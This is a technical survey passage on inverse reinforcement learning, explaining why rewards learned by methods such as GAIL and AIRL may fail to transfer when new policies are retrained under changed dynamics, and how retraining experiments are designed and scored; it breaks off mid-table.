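# Testing whether learned reward functions transfer: retraining experiments in control benchmarks and robotics

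## Learned rewards and why a change of dynamics can break them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. An algorithm receives demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert at work, and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Researchers hope that this function captures the expert's goal but not the particular movements, so that a new agent could reach the same goal with a different body or in different surroundings. To test this directly, they freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and measure how well that agent does the original task. The founding experiments, from 2017 onwards, used mazes and simulated walking robots.

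### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s (a position in a maze, say, or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s′. The rule that determines which state follows is the dynamics. It covers the agent's body as well as its surroundings, so a moved wall changes the dynamics and so does a broken leg. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function pays a number r at every step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

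r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the best return an agent can expect from there. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is how much the expected return changes, relative to V(s), if the agent takes that action first and behaves optimally afterwards. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

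Designers usually write reward functions by hand, which is difficult. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give a reward of +1 for every action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of a car already on the motorway. This covers one part of a good merge but ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each added term must be tuned against the others. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from recordings of drivers who already merge well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

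Behavioural cloning copies the expert's behaviour directly instead of learning a reward. It treats the demonstrations as a table of states and correct actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. A well-known weakness is that a small error carries the copy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. More data eases that problem but does not help when the dynamics change, because the policy reproduces actions that were good under the old dynamics. Arora and Doshi repeat an argument of the computer scientist Stuart Russell that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function stays valid. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes to introduce the field.

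In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a cloned policy is tied to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can transfer "in principle". The qualification is needed because many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere explains all of them, since every behaviour is then optimal. An IRL algorithm has to pick one candidate, and two candidates that agree perfectly in the source environment, where the expert gave the demonstrations, can disagree in a target environment with different dynamics.

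### Adversarial imitation and the vanishing reward

Many early IRL algorithms were slow because they solved a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned why an algorithm meant to imitate an expert should use so much computation to learn a reward, which does not directly specify how to act. (They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Their method, GAIL, learns the policy directly. Its design is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations of real data while a second network learns to distinguish the imitations from the real data.

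In GAIL the second network is the discriminator, D(s, a), and training repeats a short loop. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states and actions. The discriminator then takes a learning step on a classification task, with the expert's data in one class and the learner's in the other. After that the algorithm holds the discriminator still, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with a reward that is high wherever the discriminator's output points to the expert. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, improvement on either side makes the other side's task harder. If D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, the usual reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)), the form that *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives. (Ho and Ermon's own paper has the labels the other way round,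 with D high for the learner, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

This approach works well for imitation. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's method matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. The approach is still in use. *TAD* (2026) computes a reward from a discriminator's output to train robot controllers that take in images and language.

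The trouble starts when someone wants to keep the reward. For any fixed policy, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out the best possible discriminator. Carried over to imitation, it is

D(s, a) = p_expert(s, a) / (p_expert(s, a) + p_learner(s, a)),

where each p measures how often that party produces the pair. Suppose training succeeds completely. The learner then produces every pair exactly as often as the expert does, the two terms are equal, and D is 0.5 for all of them. The reward −log(1 − 0.5) is about 0.69 for every state and action. A new agent that trains on this constant learns nothing about the task. In episodes of fixed length all behaviours earn the same return. Where reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent does better by staying away from it and collecting 0.69 for longer. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning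 Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the uniform 0.5 as their reason for calling GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Before that end point, the reward carries information specific to the current learner. The discriminator separates the expert from the current policy, so its boundary moves when the policy changes. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) gives this shifting target as its main criticism of adversarial methods. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, conclude that the final reward cannot train a new policy from scratch and that users therefore discard it.

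That is too strong as a statement about practice, since real discriminators need not get to 0.5. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic, froze them, and trained new policies on each. The frozen GAIL signal took a new policy to 62% of held-out destinations, against 9% for random moves. The reward from AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues built to replace GAIL's discriminator, reached 81%. With three random seeds per method and a spread of 11 points on the GAIL figure, the gap between the two methods is suggestive and no more. The rules of movement on the map also stayed the same throughout, so the leftover GAIL signal held something about destinations, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would survive new dynamics. (Frozen rewards can fail even without such a change.)

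### What AIRL stores

AIRL, short for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, keeps GAIL's loop and changes the inside of the discriminator. In its first version the discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Only f is learned. The algorithm fills in π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). This is the learned function f plus an entropy bonus, standard in this family of methods, for keeping actions varied.

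At the end of successful training, this discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, as GAIL's does. An output of 0.5 requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a|s), and the policy π now matches the expert's. So f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which varies even though the discriminator's output is constant.

That function, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, is an excellent reward in the source environment. Fu and colleagues show that it equals the expert's advantage function (in a version that includes the entropy bonus), so it scores each action immediately and an agent training on it never has to look ahead. The same property causes a problem in a target environment. With this function in the training objective, the average reward at each step becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the expert's. The divergence measures how much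 the two policies differ, and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Under any dynamics, the agent therefore does best by matching the old policy in every state it visits, so retraining gives back the cloned policy.

### A blocked corridor

A small numerical example, with γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, shows the failure. An agent starts at S and can go left or right. In the source environment, going left leads to a cell L, and the next step from L enters the goal. A wall blocks the way right, so going right leaves the agent at S. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

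The value of L is 1, because the goal is one step away. The value of S is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going left from S is the best action, so its advantage is 0. Going right uses a step but leaves the agent at S, so the action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its advantage is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. Suppose an IRL algorithm has learned exactly these advantages and an experimenter freezes them as the reward.

The experimenter then moves the wall. In the target environment, "left" leaves the agent at S, while "right" leads to a cell R and from there to the goal. The frozen reward still gives 0 for "left" and −0.09 for "right". Advantages are never above 0, so no later step can offset the −0.09. An agent trained on this reward therefore pushes against the wall forever, which gives it the highest possible return under the learned reward but a true reward of 0. An agent trained on the goal reward goes right and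 receives 0.9.

The learned reward contained no mistake about the source environment. It would have passed any test there.

### Shaping

The advantage is the true reward with something added, and the addition has a name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. One can choose any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and replace r by

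r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This addition, called shaping, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged because its terms cancel along a path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts Φ(s₁) discounted by γ, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. Ng and colleagues wanted to use shaping to help the agent learn, since a potential that rises towards the goal gives it hints along the way and can shorten learning considerably. The same result is a problem for IRL, because we cannot tell from demonstrations of optimal behaviour whether a reward has been shaped.

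If the potential is V and the dynamics are deterministic, the shaped reward equals the advantage. In the corridor, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for the step from S to L and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 for bumping into the right-hand wall.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. The corridor agent still ends up at a wall because the shaping formula needs the next state s′, and the stored reward takes only the state and the action as input. It therefore keeps the value that was right for the old next state. When the wall moves, "left" still carries the credit for arriving at L, although the agent no longer arrives there. The stored reward is then no longer shaping in the target environment, so the proof does not apply to it.

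The table compares the two possible plans in the target environment. The last column shows the result of reapplying the shaping formula to the state the agent actually reaches.

| Plan in the target environment | Return on the goal reward | Return on the stored advantages | Return with shaping recomputed from the real next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left at the wall for ever | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
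| Go right, through R, to the goal | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0 |

Recomputing the shaping subtracts the potential of S, 0.9, from both plans' true returns, so the right plan again has the higher return. The potential assigned to R doesn't affect this result because it cancels. Using the stored advantages instead reverses the order of the two plans.

### Keeping g and discarding h

The final version of AIRL builds this distinction into the discriminator. Fu and colleagues keep the formula D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π) but split f into two learned parts:

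f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of the shaping formula and can absorb whatever the discriminator needs to match the expert's advantages. The part g is a reward that depends only on the current state, so it cannot record that "left" was once the correct move. After training, the experimenter freezes g and drops h. In the corridor, h can hold the values 0.9 for S and 1 for L, leaving g to represent the reward for the goal. Because g(s) gives the reward for being at the goal rather than for entering it, the reward comes one step later, which multiplies every return by 0.9 and leaves their ranking unchanged. In experiments with a moved wall and with a disabled simulated robot, the state-only version transferred but the state-action version did not.

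A state-only reward cannot express a preference between two actions in the same state, such as a penalty on motor effort. Learning it also requires the next state for every transition. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) returns to the state-action form because many applications have no accurate simulator to supply that next state. Methods that do this may still produce excellent imitation, but they learn the kind of reward that failed in the corridor.

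The split also does not guarantee that g is correct. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Gleave and Toyer call the proof's assumptions strong and point out in particular that it requires training to reach a global optimum, which AIRL does not generally guarantee.

The corridor shows another gap, unrelated to shaping. No agent reaches R in the source environment, so R appears in neither the expert's data nor the learner's, and changing its reward there changes no observable behaviour. Villin and colleagues list such unreachable states, along with shaping, as the things that demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave undetermined. A neural network will still output some number for R. If that number happens to be −2, a new agent trained on g stays at S, even though g is correct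 in every state the experimenter could have checked.

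## How a retraining test is run and scored

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran retraining tests on rewards learned from preferences, meaning judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The test works the same way for rewards learned from demonstrations. McKinney and colleagues credit a short, early version of it to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Written out in full for demonstrations, the protocol has six steps:

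1. Train an expert on a known reward and record its behaviour.
2. Hide that reward and learn a new one from the recordings in the source environment. A policy usually trains alongside it (the co-trained policy).
3. Freeze the learned reward.
4. Create a new policy with random weights.
5. Train the new policy on the frozen reward, in the source environment or in a target environment.
6. Score the new policy with the hidden reward from step 1.

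Papers make different choices at nearly every step, and a reward that passes under one set of choices can fail under another.

### The expert and the hidden reward

In most of these studies, the expert is a trained policy. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on a hand-written reward, then withheld that reward from the IRL algorithm to imitate a designer who wants a task solved without writing a reward. McKinney and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that chooses between two clips with probabilities based on their ground-truth rewards. The program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips for their simulated robot.

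Recordings of real people come without a known reward, so step 6 needs a substitute. In their work on Arctic voyages, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues counted how often the new policy reached the destination within 512 moves. This count leaves out anything else the crews cared about, such as avoiding ice.

The reward network must also receive everything the ground-truth reward depends on, or it can fail for reasons unrelated to the learning method. In the standard version of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the true reward is not strictly a function of what the agent observes, so McKinney and colleagues used a modified version that adds the robot's horizontal position to the observation.

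### Freezing the reward

Fu and colleagues freeze AIRL's g, but an experimenter could also freeze f, which includes the shaping term. The co-trained policy's training signal, f − log π, is a poor choice to freeze because it changes with the policy.

New policies reached 81% of Arctic destinations when the frozen reward was AIRL's g, and 59% when it was a discriminator's raw output. The two rewards came from separately trained models, so the gap reflects differences in training as well as in the choice of output. A cleaner comparison in the same study used a single learned reward with and without a shaping term. This reward came from the original code of PEMIRL, an AIRL variant that also infers a hidden context for each vessel. New policies reached 35% of destinations with the reward alone and 43% with the shaping term added, but results varied so much across the three seeds (standard deviations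 of 24 and 21 points) that the improvement may be noise.

The experimenter must also decide which version of the reward to freeze, since it changes throughout training. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward taken from the end of training can be hard to optimise from scratch, because it fits the latest policy and can lose the signal it gave to earlier ones. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) kept the trajectories of all past policies and averaged the outputs of five discriminators. For their linear reward, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues chose the version that best predicted held-out voyages, from iteration 40 of 200, but they ran the adversarial methods for 500 iterations without early stopping. Choosing the version whose retrained policies score best on the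 ground truth would be cheating, because it would use the hidden reward to select the learned one.

Normalisation matters because preferences determine only which clips score higher, so the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary, and deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to scale. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial and error. McKinney and colleagues normalised the half-cheetah reward with a moving average while learning it, but passed the raw output through a different normalising layer during retraining. The co-trained and retrained policies therefore received differently scaled rewards from the same network.

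Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant is sure to preserve the best policy only if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode. Take a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent learns to reach the goal quickly. Subtracting the mean reward of −1 turns every step's reward into 0, so the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal. If running averages keep updating after step 3, the reward is not really frozen. McKinney and colleagues froze these averages too in their grid-world experiments.

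### Training the new policy

The random start in step 4 makes the test hard. A new policy begins by acting randomly, and the frozen reward has to guide it from there to completing the task. A co-trained policy improves together with the reward, so it rarely needs guidance later in situations it met only early in training. Ni and colleagues, for example, started each round of co-training from the previous round's networks.

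The studies also use different reinforcement learning algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learn from the current policy's experience, while soft actor-critic (SAC) stores and reuses old experience. The choice of algorithm can change the result, as later experiments show. The table gives the designs of the main experiments.

| Study | Retraining algorithm | Runs | Where the new policy trains |
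|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | 5 | Target |
| Ni and colleagues | SAC | 3 | Source and target |
| McKinney and colleagues | SAC | 10 learned rewards, 5 new policies on each | Source |
| Sapora and colleagues | PPO | 5 | Source and target |
| Vaidheeswaran and colleagues | PPO | 3 | Source |

Learning the reward again from a new seed gives a different reward, and retraining on the same reward from a new seed gives a different policy. McKinney and colleagues' design separates these two sources of variation by training five policies on each of ten rewards. An experimenter can then see whether some rewards are consistently bad or whether every reward works only some of the time. Training five policies on a single reward would not show how well the method's next reward would work.

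Reporting only the best seed hides both kinds of variation. For a simulated robot with two disabled legs, Ni and colleagues report a return of 141.1 for their method in the main text and 232.5 in an appendix. The appendix figure is from the best seed and uses up to 50 expert trajectories, so we can't tell from it how much the extra data helped.

Longer training can also make the result worse. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues retrained for 200 iterations of 64 voyages each. With their linear reward, the share of voyages that reached the destination peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as the agent learned to loiter in high-reward cells instead of finishing. They scored the average over the last 40 iterations, which includes the decline. Scoring the peak would have more than doubled the result, but someone without access to the true goal would not know to stop training there.

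### What the comparison runs isolate

A retrained policy's return means little without other returns to set beside it.

The co-trained policy shows whether reward learning produced good behaviour, but it is a poor guide to the frozen reward because it can do much worse or much better than new policies trained on that reward. In the Arctic study, the policy trained alongside a PEMIRL reward reached 4.2% of destinations, fewer than random moves did, while new policies trained on the frozen reward reached 59%. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found the reverse in a small maze where a point has to get around a wall. The policy co-trained with a state-only AIRL reward had a return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen AIRL reward in the same maze averaged −27.3.

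That last number comes from retraining in the source environment, where the dynamics stay the same and only the learner changes. Any failure there must come from the reward, the way the experimenter froze or scaled it, or the new training run.

Policy transfer measures how much the change of dynamics matters by running the old policy in the target environment without further training. The target environment hardly tests the reward if the old policy still does well there, but a poor result means the task needs new behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a case where a cloned policy acts almost meaninglessly in the target environment. The paper also uses a less common baseline, planning in the target environment with an arbitrary reward from the set that explains the demonstrations. A learning method should at least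 beat this baseline.

A random policy provides a baseline score, which may not be zero. In some tasks this baseline is too low. If a fall ends the episode, a constant positive reward at every step teaches a robot to stay upright, even though that reward contains no information about the expert. Training a policy on the constant reward would show how much of the score comes from the rule that ends the episode.

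The oracle is a policy trained in the target environment on the ground-truth reward. If it uses the same algorithm and training budget as the retrained policy, its return shows what that algorithm can achieve there with a correct reward. Ni and colleagues trained new policies with SAC but list an oracle return of 315.5, which Fu and colleagues obtained with TRPO. The gap between the new policies' return and the oracle's therefore reflects both the quality of the learned reward and the difference between the algorithms.

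### The normalised score

Returns from different environments have different units, so a common way to compare them is

score = (retrained return − baseline return) / (oracle return − baseline return).

A score of 0 means the retrained policy does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it does as well as the oracle. The formula doesn't specify the baseline, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a retrained policy has a return of 200 in an environment where the oracle's return is 300, a random policy's is −100 and the transferred policy's is 150. The retrained policy scores 0.75 if the baseline is the random policy, but about 0.33 if it is the transferred policy.

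| Baseline | Baseline return | Score of the retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −100 | 300/400 = 0.75 |
| Zero | 0 | 200/300 = 0.67 |
| Policy transfer | 150 | 50/150 = 0.33 |

With the random policy as the baseline, the score measures how much of the task the agent learned. With the transferred policy as the baseline, it measures the share of the loss from the new dynamics that the learned reward recovered. This second score becomes unstable when the old policy still works well. If the transferred policy had a return of 290, the same retrained policy would score (200 − 290)/(300 − 290) = −9.

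The choice of baseline can change which of two rewards scores higher on average across environments, although it cannot change their order within one environment as long as the oracle beats the baseline. Suppose that in each of two environments the random policy has a return of −100 and the oracle 300, while the transferred policy has 200 in the first and −100 in the second. Retraining on reward X gives returns of 280 and 100, and retraining on reward Y gives 240 and 180. With the random policy as the baseline, Y has the higher average score, 0.78 against 0.73, but with the transferred policy as the baseline, X has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.55.

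Some papers skip the baseline and divide by the expert's return, as Ni and colleagues do in their source retraining tests. This is the same as setting the formula's baseline to zero, and it gives misleading scores when returns are negative. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the failed AIRL reward would score −27.3/−5.19, or about 5.3, making it look five times as good as the oracle. Ibarz and colleagues assign 0 to the random policy's return and 1 to the best return from any of their set-ups, so adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores.

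Even a proper oracle comes from a training run, so policies trained on a learned reward can outscore it. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, with the wall moved, new policies trained on a reward learned from preferences had an average return of −5.04, while policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59. The normalised score would then exceed 1.

Baselines copied from earlier papers can also contain errors. Ni and colleagues list the return of a transferred GAIL policy on the disabled robot as −29.9, a figure they took from Fu and colleagues. The original table gives −58.8 for the robot and −29.9 for a maze. AIRL's return on the robot was 130.3, which gives a normalised score of 0.51 with the correct baseline and 0.46 with the wrong one, both about halfway between the baseline and the oracle. Fu and colleagues count this as a success because the robot crawls forward, but a reader who wants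 near-oracle performance could call it a failure.

A study with several target environments, such as the ten variations of each robot's body that Sapora and colleagues sampled, also has to combine its scores. Villin and colleagues report the worst case, which is the largest shortfall from optimal performance over a set of dynamics. If perfect transfer scores 1 and complete failure scores 0, nine perfect transfers and one complete failure average 0.9, but the worst case is still complete failure.

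### Reading source and target results together

Once the experimenter sets a passing threshold, the two retraining runs have four possible outcomes. A fifth row covers studies that skip the source run.

| Source retraining | Target retraining | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The reward captures enough of the task for both environments, or the target demands little new behaviour (policy transfer can check this). |
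| Passes | Fails | The reward depends on the old dynamics, or has arbitrary values in states that only the target makes reachable, or the algorithm cannot solve the target (the oracle can check this). |
| Fails | Fails | The frozen reward cannot train a new policy anywhere, or scaling, algorithm or budget spoiled both runs. The new dynamics may add to the damage, but the test cannot show it. |
| Fails | Passes | The target is easier to explore, or the new dynamics block the route to a state that the reward wrongly favours, or the seeds were lucky. |
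| Not run | Fails | Everything listed for both kinds of target failure. |

Even two passes do not prove the reward correct, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in both environments.

The last row matters most for reading the early literature. Without a source retraining run, a target failure cannot be blamed on the new dynamics, because the same reward might have failed with no change at all. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, new policies trained on the state-only and state-action AIRL rewards had returns of −22.7 and −29.0 after the wall was moved, far below the oracle's −6.59. But the same rewards gave −27.3 and −30.7 with the wall in its original place, so the rewards had already failed in the original maze. Fu and colleagues' transfer table includes policy transfer and an oracle but no source retraining. The successes it reports are valid without that run. The failures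 fit the theory of shaped rewards, but the table alone cannot rule out that those rewards would have failed in any environment.

When retraining in the source environment fails, the experimenter trains an oracle there on the true reward to check whether the algorithm can solve the task. In the maze, it could. Even then, the learned reward may be wrong, or it may favour the right behaviour but be harder to optimise than the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can compare the retrained policy's return with the expert's under the learned reward. If the retrained policy's return is lower, training stopped short of behaviour with a higher learned return, and a better algorithm or a longer run might find it. If the retrained policy has the higher learned return but a poor true one, as when a ship earns more by loitering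 than by arriving, the learned reward is wrong and better optimisation will make the behaviour worse.

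## Retraining imitation-derived rewards in their original environment

Two studies of simulated walking robots froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them in the original environment, with opposite results. Ni and colleagues found in 2020 that new policies reached between 79% and 102% of the expert's return with two inverse reinforcement learning methods. In 2024, Sapora and colleagues found that rewards from a standard adversarial method failed on all four robots they tried.

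### Failure on four robots

The robots were Hopper (one leg), Walker (two legs), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid, and the task was to move forward. Sapora and colleagues trained each expert with PPO for 50 million steps and gave the learner 100 of its trajectories. They learned the reward with a version of GAIL whose discriminator took only the state as input. They trained the accompanying policy with PPO and used two common stabilisers, a penalty on sharp changes in the discriminator's output and learning rates that shrink during training.

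They then froze the final reward, trained new PPO policies on it with five seeds, and plotted the true return against environment steps. The paper does not include a table of final returns. On Ant, the new policies had a negative return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved at first, then levelled off below the expert. The paper suggests that these policies may be stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the policy increases the learned return, in which case extra training would not help.

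### A reward fitted to the latest policy

Because a GAIL discriminator keeps adjusting to the current policy, its final version can be useless to a policy that starts from nothing.

A made-up robot has three states: fallen, standing and walking. The expert stands 10% of the time, walks 90% of the time and never falls. An early policy is fallen 90% of the time and stands 10%. A late policy stands 20% of the time and walks 80%. The table shows the output of the best possible discriminator, p_expert / (p_expert + p_learner), for each state.

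| Learner's data | Fallen | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Late policy | undefined (0/0) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Both policies in equal parts | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The discriminator ranks the states correctly when it is trained against the early policy. By the time it is trained against the late policy, it has no data on falling, because neither the expert nor the learner falls. The network still outputs a number for the fallen state, and if that number happens to be 0.6, lying on the ground gives a higher reward than walking. This doesn't affect the co-trained policy, which no longer falls, but a new policy falls immediately and is then rewarded more for staying down than for getting up and walking.

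AIRL has the same problem until its training converges. Setting AIRL's discriminator equal to the best possible one and solving for the learned function f gives

exp f(s, a) = π(a|s) × p_expert(s, a) / p_learner(s, a).

The right-hand side contains the current policy π and the current learner's data, so f changes whenever the policy does. Ni and colleagues argue from this relation that f is not a fixed reward while the policy is changing. The ratio equals 1 and f stops changing only when the learner matches the expert.

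Both studies contrast this with older methods such as maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. Classical MaxEnt IRL trains a policy to completion on every candidate reward, so each round is already a kind of retraining test. GAIL and AIRL take only a small policy step per round, so they lack this check.

Ni and colleagues also examined some final discriminators directly, using a toy task in which an agent that always started in one corner of a square room had to spread its time evenly over the floor. The reward from their own method, f-IRL, increased with distance from that corner, which would draw a new agent outwards. The rewards they derived from the final discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX-RKL, a related adversarial method, had a different pattern that would not produce an even spread, which shows the predicted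 fault in the reward itself.

### The changes in IRL++

Sapora and colleagues call their repaired method IRL++. Some of its changes give the reward network more data from unskilled policies, and others limit the damage where data is missing.

The first change is a buffer that keeps the trajectories of all past policies. The discriminator trains against this whole history, as in the last row of the table above, so its training data still includes falls after the current policy has stopped falling.

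A buffer cannot cover states that no past policy visited, and a single network may give such a state a high reward by accident. IRL++ therefore averages five discriminators. If one of them outputs 0.6 for an unvisited state and the other four output 0.1, the average is 0.2. Networks trained on the same data could make the same error, so IRL++ trains five policies in parallel and uses data from a different one for each discriminator.

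IRL++ also resets the learner to random weights, with a probability that falls linearly during training. Without resets, a steadily improving policy may pass through the early stages of learning only once, and it may settle on one way of moving before it has explored others. After a reset, the reward network again trains on data from an unskilled policy and has to correct any rewards that mislead that policy. Frequent resets early in training bring the method closer to classical IRL, and they become rarer later so that the policy has time to match the expert.

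Finally, IRL++ replaces the usual classification loss with one that raises the network's average output on the expert's states and lowers it on the learners' states. A penalty keeps the outputs small.

To see which changes mattered, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states that the learner visited. These are the results with five learners:

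| Method | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Plain IRL | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with a larger reward network | −0.02 |
| Plain IRL with the size penalty | 0.27 |
| Plain IRL with the buffer | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with resets | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.67 |
| All changes except the buffer | 0.57 |
| All changes except resets | 0.25 |

Resets had by far the largest effect. Adding them alone achieved nearly the full improvement, and removing them from the full set of changes lost most of it. This fits the idea that the final reward lacks information about learners early in training. The larger network made results worse, so the original network was probably not too small to represent the reward. With a single learner, the correlation was −0.02 for plain IRL and 0.41 with all the changes.

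Correlation is an indirect measure, because shaping can lower a reward's correlation with the true one without changing the best policy. The retraining curves are more direct evidence. Given enough time, new policies trained on the IRL++ reward did much better than those trained on the plain reward, but learning was still slow on Walker and Ant.

### Evolving a shaping term

A reward can favour the right behaviour and still be slow to learn from. IRL training doesn't correct this, because it compares the expert's return with the learner's, and a shaping term cancels out of that comparison. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a second stage to their method, EvIL, that searches for a shaping potential Φ that speeds up learning.

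The search uses evolution strategies, which improve a set of parameters by trying random variations and need no gradient through the training process. Each generation has four steps:

1. Make 64 copies of the potential's parameters θ and add different random noise εᵢ to each.
2. For each copy, train a new policy from random weights on the learned reward plus the shaping term, recording its return after every update.
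3. Add up those returns to get the area under the learning curve, Aᵢ, which is large when the policy improves early.
4. Move θ towards the noise that produced large areas: θ ← θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ Aᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size, N the number of copies and σ the scale of the noise.

The returns in step 2 are computed from the learned reward because the true reward is hidden. The shaping term can therefore speed up learning of the behaviour the frozen reward favours, but it cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The potentials cancel exactly over each episode, so no copy can get a larger area just by adding reward.

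With 300 generations, the search needs 19,200 training runs per robot. The runs are short, covering only the first 20% of normal training for Hopper and Walker. Even so, Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the search would cost more than it saves if the robot had to practise in the real world. They recommend it when real practice is expensive and a cheap simulator is available for the search.

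The evolved shaping improved retraining on every robot. New policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the plain IRL reward.

In theory, the optimal policy's value function is a simpler potential that should work at least as well and spare the agent from looking ahead. Sapora and colleagues tried this with the expert's critic, the network that estimated state values during the expert's training. It helped on Ant but hindered learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suggest that the critic is accurate only in states the expert visits, and that how much these differ from the states a beginner visits depends on the robot.

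That may be only part of the reason. The same study reports that a strong policy's critic speeds up training on the true reward, even though new policies also start far from the expert's states there. The problem may also be one of scale. The critic estimates returns on the true reward, but here its values are added to a learned reward whose scale is arbitrary, so the shaping term could outweigh the reward or barely affect it. Rescaling the critic's values could test this.

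### The f-IRL result

f-IRL also trains a discriminator but does not use its output as the reward. The method has a separate reward network r(s), which depends only on the state, and repeats three steps. First, SAC trains the policy on the current reward. Next, a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's states from the policy's, and its output D gives an estimate of how much more often the expert visits each state:

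u(s) = p_expert(s) / p_learner(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s)).

A small update to the reward network then increases the reward of trajectories containing many states with a high u(s). In one version of the method, the update is proportional to the covariance, across the policy's trajectories, between each trajectory's summed u(s) and its summed reward gradients.

The difference from GAIL is clearest at the end of successful training, when the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 and u is 1 everywhere. The sum of u is then the same for every trajectory, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. In GAIL, the same discriminator output would make the reward constant.

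Ni and colleagues trained experts with SAC for 1 million steps on Hopper and 3 million on the other robots, and gave each IRL method one expert trajectory. They then froze the learned rewards and trained new SAC policies on them to convergence. The table gives the new policies' returns as fractions of the expert's. The f-IRL figures are averages over three versions of the method, each of which uses a different measure of the gap between expert and learner.

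| Robot | f-IRL, co-trained | f-IRL, retrained | MaxEnt IRL, co-trained | MaxEnt IRL, retrained | AIRL, co-trained | AIRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
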